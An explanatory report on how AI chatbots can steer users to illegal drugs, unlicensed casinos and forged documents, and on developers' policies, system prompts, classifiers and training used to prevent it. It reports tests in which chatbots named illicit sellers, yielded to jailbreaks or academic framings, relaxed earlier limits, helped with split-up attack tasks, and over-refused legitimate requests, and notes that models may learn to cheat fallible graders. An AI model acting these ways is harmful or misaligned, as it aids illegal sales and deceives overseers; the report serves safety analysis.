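# Safeguards against AI chatbots helping people obtain illegal goods and services

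## How a chatbot can lead someone to illegal goods or services

Many people now use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to find products, sellers and advice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to decide what to buy. Some people ask for things that are illegal to sell or to buy, and a chatbot can help them by naming a seller, passing on a link, explaining a method or, in newer products, placing the order. Developers try to prevent this with written policies, training, filters and monitoring.

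Illicit goods and services are those that the law forbids people to buy or sell, and those that a seller offers without a legally required licence, prescription or age check. The second category causes most of the difficulty, because whether a product is illicit can depend on who is selling it.

In online gambling, for example, a casino with a national licence can legally take bets in that country, while a near-identical site without one cannot, even if another territory has registered it. The journalists Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) point out in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* that players on unlicensed sites lose the consumer protections that legal operators provide and may face scams or fraud. They cite an estimate by the market intelligence firm Yield Sec that illegal operators took more than €80 billion in 2024, or 71 per cent of the EU's online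 gambling market.

A regulated online pharmacy may send an antibiotic to a patient who has a prescription, while an illegal one sends it to anybody. Controlled drugs such as the opioid fentanyl have medical uses, but the law generally bars their sale over the internet, according to *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* (Ashraf, Mackey and Fittler, 2024). Whether a sale of protected wildlife is legal can depend on the species, the age of the item and its permits. Nobody can lawfully sell forged identity documents. A rule that a chatbot must never name a seller would therefore suit forged passports, but it would also prevent the chatbot from directing patients to legal pharmacies for antibiotics.

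The lists of harms that researchers test against do not always match these categories. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 kinds of harmful content, drawn from safety standards and developers' usage policies. Drugs and gambling appear under illicit activity, and document forgery appears under fraud. No entry names protected wildlife, so a tester who worked only from such a list might never ask a chatbot about it.

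### Three routes to the seller or the method

The simplest route is through what the model learned in training. Developers train language models on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and a model retains many of the facts and procedures in that text, including some of what illegal sellers publish to promote themselves. It can then answer a user's question without looking anything up. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) notes two weaknesses in such answers, which are that the training text stops at a cut-off date and that models sometimes invent things. A shop that a model names in this way may have closed or may never have existed. Methods go out of date more slowly, so this route matters more for explanations than for addresses. Safety training does not remove the underlying material. Ma and colleagues found that all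 23 models they studied could still produce harmful content in all 15 of the study's broad categories.

Retrieval lets a model use live web pages in its answers, which makes up for its training cut-off date but also opens another route to illegal goods and services. A search component finds pages that seem relevant to the user's question, and the software joins their text to the question before giving both to the model. Luo and colleagues write this process as R = M(Q ‖ S(Q)), where Q is the question, S(Q) the search results, ‖ the joining of the two texts, M the model, and R the reply. The user sees the reply, usually with references after each paragraph and a longer list of sources that opens with a click. A seller who gets a page into the search results can change the reply without touching the model.

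The same researchers tested seven AI search products with queries based on 100 websites that threat-detection services had flagged and the researchers had confirmed as harmful. They rated 47 per cent of the replies as risky, and 34 per cent cited the harmful material directly in the answer. The rate for everyday questions is probably much lower, because these queries were based on sites known to be harmful. The flagging services also track cyber threats such as phishing, so the result is only indirect evidence about pharmacies or casinos.

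In July 2023, Ashraf and colleagues asked Microsoft's and Google's AI search tools where to buy six medicines online, using both generic and brand names. Of the 262 links returned, 42 led to illegal pharmacies. When asked about buying fentanyl, Microsoft's Bing Chat declined, explained the danger and offered to find addiction treatment, but the first link below that text led to an illegal pharmacy. The link appears to have come from the ordinary search ranking, where illegal pharmacies try to rank highly. Both products have changed a great deal since then, but any system that writes its text and picks its links separately can fail in the same way.

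The newest route is through agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing, filling in forms or buying. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which works directly on websites for the user, for instance to book appointments, in July 2025 (AI Agent Index, *ChatGPT Agent*). OpenAI added payment in November 2026. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how the agent helps prepare the purchase, and the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. A payment token replaces the card details. The service began with US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan, and OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

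This kind of approval protects cardholders from purchases they did not want. It does not verify that the shop holds a pharmacy licence, and a buyer who wants an illicit item will approve the purchase. Limiting which merchants an agent may pay could help more. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports plans for merchant restrictions and spending caps, but users would set them.

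### Pointing and instructing

A chatbot can point someone to a seller by name or link, or instruct them in how to make a drug, forge a document or get round an age check. A single conversation can include both. The chatbots that Peigné and Portocarrero tested recommended unlicensed casinos in three quarters of replies and, when asked, explained how to reach them. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* that the problem persisted in October.

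Giving instructions and pointing someone to a seller call for different safeguards. The harm in instructions is in the text itself, so a trained reviewer or an automated system can read a reply and decide whether it reveals too much. Pointing is harder to spot because a sentence that recommends a pharmacy reads the same whether or not the pharmacy is licensed. Whether it is licensed depends on a regulator's register, the user's country and the date. Ashraf and colleagues could not classify their links by reading the chatbots' replies, so two of them independently examined each website, checked it against two databases of legitimate and rogue pharmacies, and looked for signs such as the sale of prescription medicines without a prescription. A model that answers from training alone cannot make equivalent checks.

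### Who is asking

Some users knowingly seek illegal goods or services. The important question about them is how much a chatbot adds to what they could find anyway, but surveys seldom separate them from people who bought something illegal unknowingly. Crowdfund Insider's *Report Analyzes American E-Commerce Counterfeit Trends* (2025), for example, describes a survey by a market research firm and the AI company Red Points in which 28 per cent of Americans who had bought counterfeits online said AI tools had helped in their search. The survey included people who didn't know they were buying fakes, so the figure does not show how many had set out to buy one.

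Other users are vulnerable, and a recommendation can undo a protection they chose for themselves. A self-exclusion scheme, such as Gamstop in the UK or Oasis in Germany, is a register through which people block themselves from licensed gambling sites. Locally regulated operators must take part but unlicensed ones do not, so a chatbot that names an unlicensed site to someone on the register gives them a way to gamble again. There are similar concerns about young users. Peigné and Portocarrero cite a 2024 European school survey in which almost a quarter of students aged 15 to 16 had gambled for money in the past year. Yet many sensitive questions are only requests for information. One in three young adults use chatbots to learn about drugs and alcohol, according to Euronews' *One in three young adults use AI chatbots for drug and alcohol* (2026), and a chatbot that turned them all away would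 send some to worse sources.

A chatbot can also send someone who wants a lawful product to an untrustworthy seller. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a study in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, which impersonated retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs, appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop and only 9 per cent warned against it. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* describes how scammers built convincing copies of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website after the retailer stopped being an independent business, and how these copies appeared in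 ChatGPT's shopping results.

The same question about where to buy a sedative online could come from a patient with a prescription, a person with a dependency or somebody who plans to resell the pills. A refusal, in which the model declines all or part of a request, may be right for the reseller. For the patient it is an over-refusal, because the request is legitimate under the developer's own policy. Refusing also does little for the shopper looking for shoes, who needs the address of the real shop.

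### A single recommendation in place of a list

Illegal sellers reached buyers through search engines long before chatbots existed. Ashraf and colleagues report that in an earlier study of Google results in 12 European countries, 19.8 per cent of links were compromised. They describe their chatbot findings as in line with the older ones, but their study did not include a comparison group using conventional search. It is therefore not clear that AI search returns more bad links than conventional search.

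A search results page shows many sites side by side and leaves the choice to the user, who can compare addresses and notice if two shops claim the same name. A chatbot often gives one recommendation, or a short list with reasons, and the reasons can make it sound as if someone checked the sellers when nobody did. After comparing eight AI search engines, Columbia Journalism Review warned that their authoritative tone makes it hard to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and ConsumerAffairs reports that AI models recommended it in up to 100 per cent of test runs. Roughly half of the suggested brands also changed when the researchers asked the same question twice, which suggests that the sellers were not carefully vetted.

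More people are now exposed to answers of this kind. *Can you trust AI?*, an article by Laughlin for the consumer organisation Which?, reports that over half of 4,189 UK adults surveyed in September 2025 used AI to search the web. But unlike a list of links, a chatbot can ask which country the user is in, explain why a prescription matters or decline to name a seller, though whether it does so depends on its safeguards.

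### The layers of protection

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says it writes policies, shapes training, tests its models, enforces its policies in real time and looks for new forms of misuse. These safeguards might apply when a user asks for an online pharmacy that sells a particular sedative.

The developer first sets a policy, which might allow the chatbot to name licensed pharmacies but forbid it to name any that sell prescription drugs without a prescription. The developer then trains the model to follow that policy by answering, refusing or giving a safe completion, which is a reply that offers as much help as the policy allows and leaves out the harmful part. Some users try to get around this training with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks can work because training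 changes how the model tends to reply but leaves much of its harmful knowledge in place.

Safety classifiers provide a second check. They are automated systems that label requests or replies as allowed or harmful, and because they are separate from the chatbot's model, they may still catch wording that gets past it. They are better at detecting harmful instructions than referrals to illegal sellers, because the text of a reply does not reveal whether a pharmacy has a licence.

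Retrieval filters do that job by checking pages and links before the user sees them. Ashraf and colleagues call for these checks to include real-time verification of pharmacies, which could have caught the link under the fentanyl refusal. But filters also make mistakes. Luo and colleagues' defence dealt with around 83 per cent of high-risk replies but labelled 34 per cent of harmless web addresses as malicious. A pharmacy filter with that error rate would hide many lawful pharmacies from patients.

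A long run of questions about identity documents from the same account may justify a closer look, even though one such question means little. Anthropic advises businesses that build products on Claude to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. It also invites them to send a scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can trace violations more precisely while protecting the user's privacy. Monitoring accounts across conversations can catch a persistent buyer or a forger, but it comes too late to help a shopper who asked one ordinary question and paid a fake shop.

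## Deciding what the model should refuse and what it should answer

All of these safeguards enforce a rule that someone must first write. Telling a model to avoid anything illegal is a poor rule on its own, because laws mostly govern what people do, while a developer has to govern what a model writes. Buying fentanyl from a dealer is a crime, but asking about the penalty or how to recognise an overdose is lawful. The rule doesn't make clear whether the model should answer such questions, and a cautious model might refuse both.

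### From a legal term to a rule

Developers usually start with a usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product. An archived version of Anthropic's policy listed "any illegal activity" among the banned uses concerning illegal or highly regulated goods and services. Readers have to work out how such a broad ban applies to a particular request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* keeps a general ban on illegal activity but lists specific acts under it, including illegally producing, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled or regulated substances. That wording covers buyers as well as dealers, and the word "illegally" allows for lawful activity by pharmacists and patients with prescriptions. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a third-party summary, gives 12 November 2026 as the date the policy took effect.

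The verbs in these lists affect what they cover. Another archived version of Anthropic's policy had a heading that forbade customers to create illegal or highly regulated weapons or goods, or to "facilitate the exchange" of them. A ban on facilitating the exchange would cover a chatbot that passes on a dealer's address, which a ban on selling alone would miss because the chatbot sells nothing itself.

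A usage policy is written for people, and a developer can suspend a customer who breaks it. The model needs separate instructions about its replies, including what it should answer. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, is the safe completion rate, the share of cases where the model's reply and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI also assesses how often the model refuses legitimate requests or adds judgmental warnings to its answers. Testers can count these errors only if the policy describes legitimate requests as well as prohibited ones.

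Fraud is simpler to write a rule for than drugs or gambling, because no regulator licenses it and it is wrong whoever commits it. Anthropic's help article *Using agents according to our usage policy* bans customers from using agents to produce content that leads to phishing, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) or fraud. It also bans impersonation without consent and sites that imitate legitimate ones. OpenAI judges what an agent does as well as what it writes, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor. Recognising fraud is harder than writing the rule, because an email asking a customer to confirm a payment reads much the same whether a bank or a thief requests it.

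### Anthropic's instructions on illegal drugs

Anthropic publishes much of its Claude app's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, has a paragraph on illegal substances. In it, Anthropic tells the model to give no guidance on synthesis, production or distribution. The model "can and should" give life-saving information, such as dangerous interactions, overdose signs and when to get help, but it should decline to give specific protocols for dosing, timing, administration or combinations. It may instead refer people to established sources of harm reduction, which is information meant to make drug use less dangerous without requiring that it stop. The prompt lists DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki.

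The previous rule was shorter. In the June prompt for the preceding model, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic told Claude that it should generally decline specific guidance on using illicit drugs, "even if the purported intent is preemptive harm reduction". That prompt already required Claude to give life-saving information. The September text forbids much the same things and adds distribution, so the practical change may be modest. Anthropic also added examples of what the model should say and somewhere to send people. It dropped the phrase about purported intent, which had required the model to set aside harm reduction, the reason many people have for asking.

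The software developer Simon Willison compared the new prompt with earlier ones in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and found that no previous Claude prompt on record had included the address of a non-Anthropic website. He also pointed out that parts of the prompt remain unpublished. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from the published text, the model described extra blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds for particular tools. The model may therefore receive instructions about drugs beyond the published paragraph.

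Other Claude models have differently worded prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has versions from July, October and November, and none contains a paragraph on illegal drugs. Opus 5 must not give information for creating harmful substances or weapons, and it has a general instruction to help unless doing so would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Careful readers could disagree about whether a question on dosing meets that test. Users can switch models mid-conversation, so the same question could fall under two different written rules in one chat. The November version also lists a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic writes a prompt for each model, so the September paragraph may not carry over to Fable 5.2 unchanged.

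Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows how the model behaves without these instructions. Anthropic tested it on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt, 94.67 per cent of replies gave no help with the harm, compared with 96.34 per cent for Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer.

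With a near-final version of the app's prompt, the overall rate rose to 99.53 per cent, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from zero to 0.34 per cent. The prompt contains far more than the drug paragraph, so these totals do not isolate that paragraph's effect, although Anthropic reports that the prompt substantially reduces this problem. Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface write their own instructions, which would need to address the same problem.

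Whether the injection answer was a failure depends on the policy. A worker at a needle exchange might have given the same advice. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative and notes that many of the replies it marked down discouraged drug use. The score measures how well the model follows Anthropic's rule, and a developer with a different rule would mark some of the same replies as correct.

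### A ladder of requests about one drug

Fentanyl is a good test of such a rule because it has medical uses and a large illegal trade. The table lists requests about it roughly from least to most risky. The verdicts on overdose, alcohol, dosing and manufacture follow the Fable 5.1 instructions. The drug paragraph does not mention legal status, test strips or buying, so the verdicts on those need other grounds.

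| Request about fentanyl | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it legal to possess it? | Answer | People need to know the law to obey it. The reply should name the country or state it applies to. |
| What does an overdose look like? | Answer at once, starting with emergency help | Someone may be dying, and the facts are of little use for doing harm. |
| Is it dangerous with alcohol? | Answer | A warning about an interaction can save a life. |
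| How do test strips work? | Answer, with a note on local law | Testing can stop someone taking fentanyl without knowing it. |
| How much should I take without a prescription? | Decline the amount, then give warnings and a referral | Nobody in the conversation knows how strong the drug is. |
| Where can I buy it without a prescription? | Decline, and offer a doctor or treatment service | Naming a seller would help complete an illegal sale. |
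| How do I make it? | Decline | Even part of a method could help a manufacturer. |

A warning about a drug interaction can turn into advice about combining drugs. Telling someone that alcohol makes fentanyl more dangerous is a warning, but Fable 5.1 should decline to help them find a drug that mixes well with fentanyl. A user could also get that advice through a series of separate questions. For weapons, Anthropic tells Opus 5 to judge the cumulative output of a conversation instead of each message alone, and a drug policy could include the same instruction.

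Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon make the case for answering questions about test strips in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*. They describe explaining how to test a substance for fentanyl as a safety function and note that most US states permit the strips. A model that applies the ban on "administration" protocols strictly might still refuse, so a developer who wants it to answer should explicitly allow questions about test strips in the policy.

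How the model should handle a dosing question depends heavily on where the drug came from. A patient with a fentanyl prescription is asking about a lawful medicine and can check the answer against a label or with a pharmacist. Anthropic's October and November prompts for Opus 5 also rely on labels for children's over-the-counter medicines. They have the model look up the official label and report the dose it states, or give no number from memory if it can't find the label. A powder from a dealer has no reliable label, so any figure the model gave would assume a strength that nobody had measured.

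The Fable 5.1 paragraph rules out guidance on distribution but does not mention acquisition, so a literal reader might conclude that it covers only dealers. Anthropic's usage policy covers buyers too, because it lists acquiring controlled substances among the banned acts. A developer could avoid this inconsistency by using the same verbs in both documents.

A user's state of mind can change whether the model should answer any of these requests. If someone mentions emotional distress and asks about medications or other possible means of self-harm, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to withhold the information and respond to the distress. A worried parent who asks which amounts of a medicine are dangerous may need a direct warning, but someone who asks the same question after saying they want to die needs a different reply.

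### A ladder for identity documents

The safest requests about identity documents come from victims. Someone whose passport was stolen needs to know whom to tell and how to replace it, and the model should answer in full. It should do the same for someone who suspects that a criminal has opened an account in their name.

If a landlord or bar worker asks how to spot a fake ID, the model can describe the security features that issuing authorities publicise for this purpose. It should not explain how to reproduce those features or which of them inspectors tend to miss, because that information would mainly help forgers.

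A film-maker who wants a prop driving licence should get a partial answer: the model can design one for an invented country, with no real seal or layout. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt has a rule on copyrighted pictures that also fits this case. Under that rule, the model should judge a request by what the finished picture would add up to, whatever the user calls it. A realistic driving licence would pass as real even if the user called it a prop.

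The model should decline to alter a date of birth on a scan of a genuine document, even if the user calls the change a correction. Only the issuing authority can make that correction, so a safe completion would explain how to apply for one. Requests for a forger's contact details or a forging method are simpler, since the model can decline them without checking any register. Some people who ask will have a lawful need, for instance because they fled a country without papers, and the model can direct them to a consulate or a legal aid service.

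Developers also have to decide how much the model should explain when it refuses. On child safety, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to state the principle but not which cues caused the refusal, because describing the boundary teaches people how to reword the request. The same reasoning applies to forgery, but it applies less well to medicines, because a patient who learns that the obstacle is a missing prescription can ask for one.

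### When the law differs from place to place

Etkin and Joralemon use psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, to show how differences in law between places complicate a rule. Oregon and Colorado have set up therapeutic programmes with licensed facilitators, but US federal law still prohibits the drug. The same dosing advice might therefore support therapy allowed by the state in Portland, Oregon, and help someone commit a serious federal crime in Boise, Idaho. They write that current models generally cannot adjust their advice to the user's jurisdiction. Fable 5.1's paragraph on "illegal substances" does not specify which jurisdiction's law applies.

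A developer could apply the strictest law everywhere. That rule would be easy to write and test, but it would stop adults from getting help with things that are lawful where they live, such as licensed gambling. Following the law in each user's location would be fairer, but the developer would need to know that location and keep a current record of the law there. The location may be wrong, for example when someone is travelling, and the record may be out of date.

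It may be more practical to adapt only the replies that help complete a transaction to the user's location. Everyone could get the same warnings and the same explanation of how the law differs between places. The model would name a casino or pharmacy only if the user's country was known and the seller's licence there had been checked. If the country was unknown, the model could prompt the user for it or point to the regulator's register. For psilocybin, it could explain Oregon's programme and leave the dose to a licensed facilitator.

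### Users under 18

Most chatbot users can legally buy age-restricted goods, such as alcohol and tobacco, but underage users cannot. OpenAI sets stricter thresholds for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, in areas that include access to age-restricted goods and services, eating disorders and sexual content. It trained GPT-6 Astra to follow these thresholds and added protections outside the model, including tools for parents and limits on some sensitive content.

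OpenAI tested Astra on difficult cases, many derived from real use. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, and one of the two largest gains was in the category covering age-restricted goods, services and dangerous challenges. OpenAI cautions that results on these cases do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Anthropic relies more on keeping minors out. It limits its consumer app to adults and requires businesses that serve minors to add further safeguards. It still tells Fable 5.1 to keep the conversation age-appropriate if there are signs that the user is a minor, and otherwise to treat the user as a capable adult. A teenager who lied about their age to get into the app would receive adult answers until something in the conversation indicated that they were a minor. Age prediction can also mistake a teenager for an adult, and it may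 put an adult under a teenager's rules.

A stricter threshold for minors makes most sense for purchases. If an adult asks which shops deliver wine, a chatbot can name some. If a 15-year-old asks, it can explain the age limit and the health risks, and leave out the shops. It should refuse to help users of any age get round an age check. Its answers about the signs of an overdose should also be the same for everyone, because a teenager needs that information as much as an adult does, and may be slower to call for help for fear of getting into trouble.

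### Claimed professions and public information

People often explain why they are asking, and a chatbot usually cannot check the explanation. Anthropic handles such claims differently depending on what a user could gain by lying. The Opus 5 rule on children's medicines does not apply to healthcare professionals asking for work, so a user can avoid it by claiming to be a nurse. This lie would gain the user little, because the dose is on the packet anyway. For harmful substances and weapons, where a successful lie could give the user a method for making something deadly, Anthropic tells both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 not to justify helping by assuming a legitimate research purpose.

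Models do not always follow written rules on this point. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 seemed somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. It also sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. These examples do not involve drugs, but someone asking about drug synthesis could just as easily claim to be a student.

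Developers can also check credentials outside the conversation. Anthropic gives vetted people and organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including through its life sciences programme. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards in some high-risk fields. A similar scheme could let staff at poison control centres or drug services ask questions that the public app declines, without the model having to judge whether they are who they say they are.

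OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it flags as potentially high risk, and to treat a wider range of their dual-use requests (those that could serve harmless or harmful ends) with caution. A written policy should cover who can be flagged and how they can have the flag removed, because a chemist flagged by mistake would otherwise face refusals that colleagues don't.

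Another common argument against refusing is that the information is already public. If anyone can find a method in a library, a refusal inconveniences honest users and may barely slow down a determined criminal. Anthropic rejects this reasoning for harmful substances and weapons, and tells Fable 5.1 not to rationalise helping on the grounds that the information is public. The best argument for its position is that a chatbot does more than retrieve a page. It can gather scattered facts, put them in order, fill in what one source left out and answer questions when something goes wrong. How much this helps a would-be manufacturer is an empirical question.

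Public availability should carry more weight in the decision to answer when the information is less dangerous and protects people. Health services publish overdose signs because they want everyone to know them. Repeating a fact printed on a medicine's label is also easy to justify. But the fact that a synthesis route is somewhere on the web is very little evidence that it should have been published.

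### The dispute over harm reduction

The sharpest disagreement is about people who use drugs, or intend to, and want to do so less dangerously. Euronews covered the survey of young adults in the United States, mentioned earlier, in October 2026, and researchers warned that chatbots could spread misinformation about substance use. The survey's one-in-three figure includes anyone looking up drug-related information, so it doesn't measure how many asked how to take a drug or what they did with the answer. It does suggest that any rule a developer chooses will affect many people.

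Etkin and Joralemon call refusing every question about drug interactions an "abdication" and argue that it pushes patients towards worse information. Harm-reduction organisations report that some people use AI because they feel too stigmatised to ask a clinician. If a chatbot refuses to answer these people, referring them to a doctor may not work, because they are already avoiding doctors.

Etkin and Joralemon take their model from medicine. American doctors who prescribe Schedule I drugs, the most tightly restricted class under US federal law, risk prosecution and the loss of their licence. No federal law stops them from counselling patients who use those drugs, and the American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends education and counselling on safer use. Courts have also required doctors to warn patients about dangerous interactions, including those with illicit drugs a patient is already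 taking. Etkin and Joralemon would apply a comparable principle to chatbots, which would not help people obtain illicit drugs but would give them information that could save their lives.

The opposing worry is that advice on how to take a drug makes taking it easier. A clear schedule of amounts and times could reassure someone who was still hesitating, and a confident error in it could kill them. The Petrie-Flom Center article itself lends some support to this concern, noting that poison control centres and emergency departments report patients who acted on chatbot advice about drug interactions. It also cites a 2024 study which found that chatbots could give high-quality answers on substance use and recovery but occasionally gave dangerous disinformation. Medical disclaimers appeared in an average of 26 per cent of AI responses in 2022 but under 1 per cent in 2025, so users now get fewer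 reminders to check.

The comparison with doctors also has limits. A doctor can examine the patient, ask about other medicines and arrange a follow-up visit, and may lose their licence for careless advice, whereas a chatbot has only what the user types. This weakens the case for personalised dosing advice far more than the case for general warnings, because the signs of an opioid overdose do not depend on the patient's medical history.

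The two sides agree on many requests. Anthropic's rule and the Petrie-Flom Center article both favour answering questions about dangerous interactions and overdoses, and both oppose help with manufacture. Etkin and Joralemon's clearest examples of good harm reduction are test strips, interaction risks and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. They discuss dosing only to show that the same guidance could be lawful in one state and criminal in another. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about amounts, timing, methods of taking a drug and deliberate combinations.

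Strict rules prevent harm if most people give up on the drug after a refusal, but they may lead to deaths if most ask a forum or a dealer instead and take it anyway. The survey and the article do not measure what people do after a refusal. A developer who tracked individual users to find out could frighten off the people it wanted to study, which is why Etkin and Joralemon recommend looking at overall patterns of risk.

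Until better evidence exists, a referral is a reasonable compromise, though its value depends on where it leads. Etkin and Joralemon want chatbots to direct people to addiction specialists as well as harm-reduction services. The three sources in Anthropic's prompt are websites, which are no substitute for a medical examination but may suit someone who would never book an appointment. They can also lead a user to the dosing advice that the model has just declined to give. Despite this apparent inconsistency, a published page has a practical advantage over a chatbot's reply because other people can notice and correct a mistake on it, while the user may be the only person who sees a wrong dose in a private chat.

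## Training and instructing the model to follow the policy

A model's initial training gives it knowledge of drugs, forgery and fraud but no rule about when to share it. Developers teach the model to follow their policy in a later stage called post-training. The model first learns from example dialogues, then writes its own replies, which a grader scores against the policy. A system prompt adds further instructions when the product is in use.

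### Example dialogues

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a reply the developer considers correct, and training makes the model more likely to write that reply. People can write the examples, but OpenAI has a model produce many of them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe the process in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025).

Researchers attach the relevant part of the policy to a request and give both to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A second model judges the answers and discards those that break the policy. The researchers then remove the policy text and train the new model on the original request, the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the new model learns to recall and apply them without being shown them. If the request is for a sedative without a prescription,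 the reasoning model might write that naming a seller would help an illegal sale, then answer by explaining how to see a doctor.

Training examples show the model what a good reply looks like and how to handle common requests. They can't cover everything people ask, though, and the model can learn a shortcut instead of the policy. If nearly every example that mentions fentanyl ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees the word. It may then refuse a nurse who asks how to store the drug and answer a dealer who uses a slang name for it. Developers can discourage this shortcut by including pairs of requests that use the same words but call for different answers.

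Small changes in wording could determine whether o3, a 2025 OpenAI model trained either to comply or to refuse, answered a request. Yuan and colleagues asked it for the same technical details about igniting firework material in two ways. It answered one version in full but gave a one-line refusal to the other, which sounded a little more like a request for help with wrongdoing. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 based its decision on the user's apparent intent rather than on what its answer would reveal.

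### Grading and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many requests, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is usually another AI model, because people could not read enough replies. An OpenAI method called Rule-Based Rewards splits the policy into clauses to make the feedback more precise. Training uses the model's own replies, including its mistakes, so the model can learn to handle requests that the examples missed.

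The model also learns from the grader's mistakes. If the grader gives credit for any refusal on a sensitive subject, the model will refuse too often. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that models may learn to cheat or trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. A grader that sees only the conversation also cannot check a pharmacy's licence, so training can make a model careful about naming sellers but cannot keep its knowledge of which ones are licensed up to date.

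Graders can also miss intent that a user spreads over several messages. Someone planning fraud might ask how a bank usually writes to its customers, then ask for a polite letter, then ask for a more urgent tone. A grader that scored each reply separately would probably pass all of them. Developers therefore need to train and test on whole conversations.

Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model then plays that user in conversations with the model being tested. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Anthropic reports some progress on a related problem in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, which tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal sooner than previous models did. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single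 message reveals the user's intention, and found significant gains over its predecessor. Those subjects differ from buying drugs or forged documents, so the result is only indirect evidence of how the model handles such purchases.

Some requests look harmless even to a grader that reads the whole conversation, because the user has put the rest of the task somewhere else. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried this on Fable 5.1 in ten sessions, splitting forbidden computer security tasks into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows. Six sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with help from a second, less capable model. When testers stated the real objective, Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request. Better training of one model would not fully solve the problem of split tasks, since the model was supposed to help with each piece.

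### How safe completion changes the reward

OpenAI's older method rewarded the model for making the right choice between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues instead reward it for giving as much help as the policy allows. Their example dialogues teach three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests in full. When the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. If no part of the request is safe to answer, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

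During reinforcement learning, each reply receives two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for a reply that fully follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline, less serious ones. The helpfulness score, h, can be high for either of two reasons: the reply does what the user asked, or it supports the user's underlying goals and wellbeing with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

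r = h × s

A reply with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe reply that helps nobody also gets very little, so training pushes the model toward safe replies that are also useful.

OpenAI had to rewrite its policy to make this work. Under the old policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, as well as requests that too closely resembled them. The new policy restricts replies that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Graders check replies for step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still decline to give even general information if the user has clearly stated a wish to do harm.

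### One request under both rules

Suppose a user asks how sellers of counterfeit medicines deceive customers. The user could be a worried shopper, a journalist or someone who hopes to sell fakes. The table gives four possible replies with invented scores. In the last two columns, a yes-or-no grader gives 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Safe-completion reward (h × s) | Yes-or-no reward if the label is "refuse" | Yes-or-no reward if the label is "answer" |
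|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working plan for deceiving customers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| An overview of common tricks and how to check a pharmacy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| A refusal with a reason and a pointer to the regulator | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

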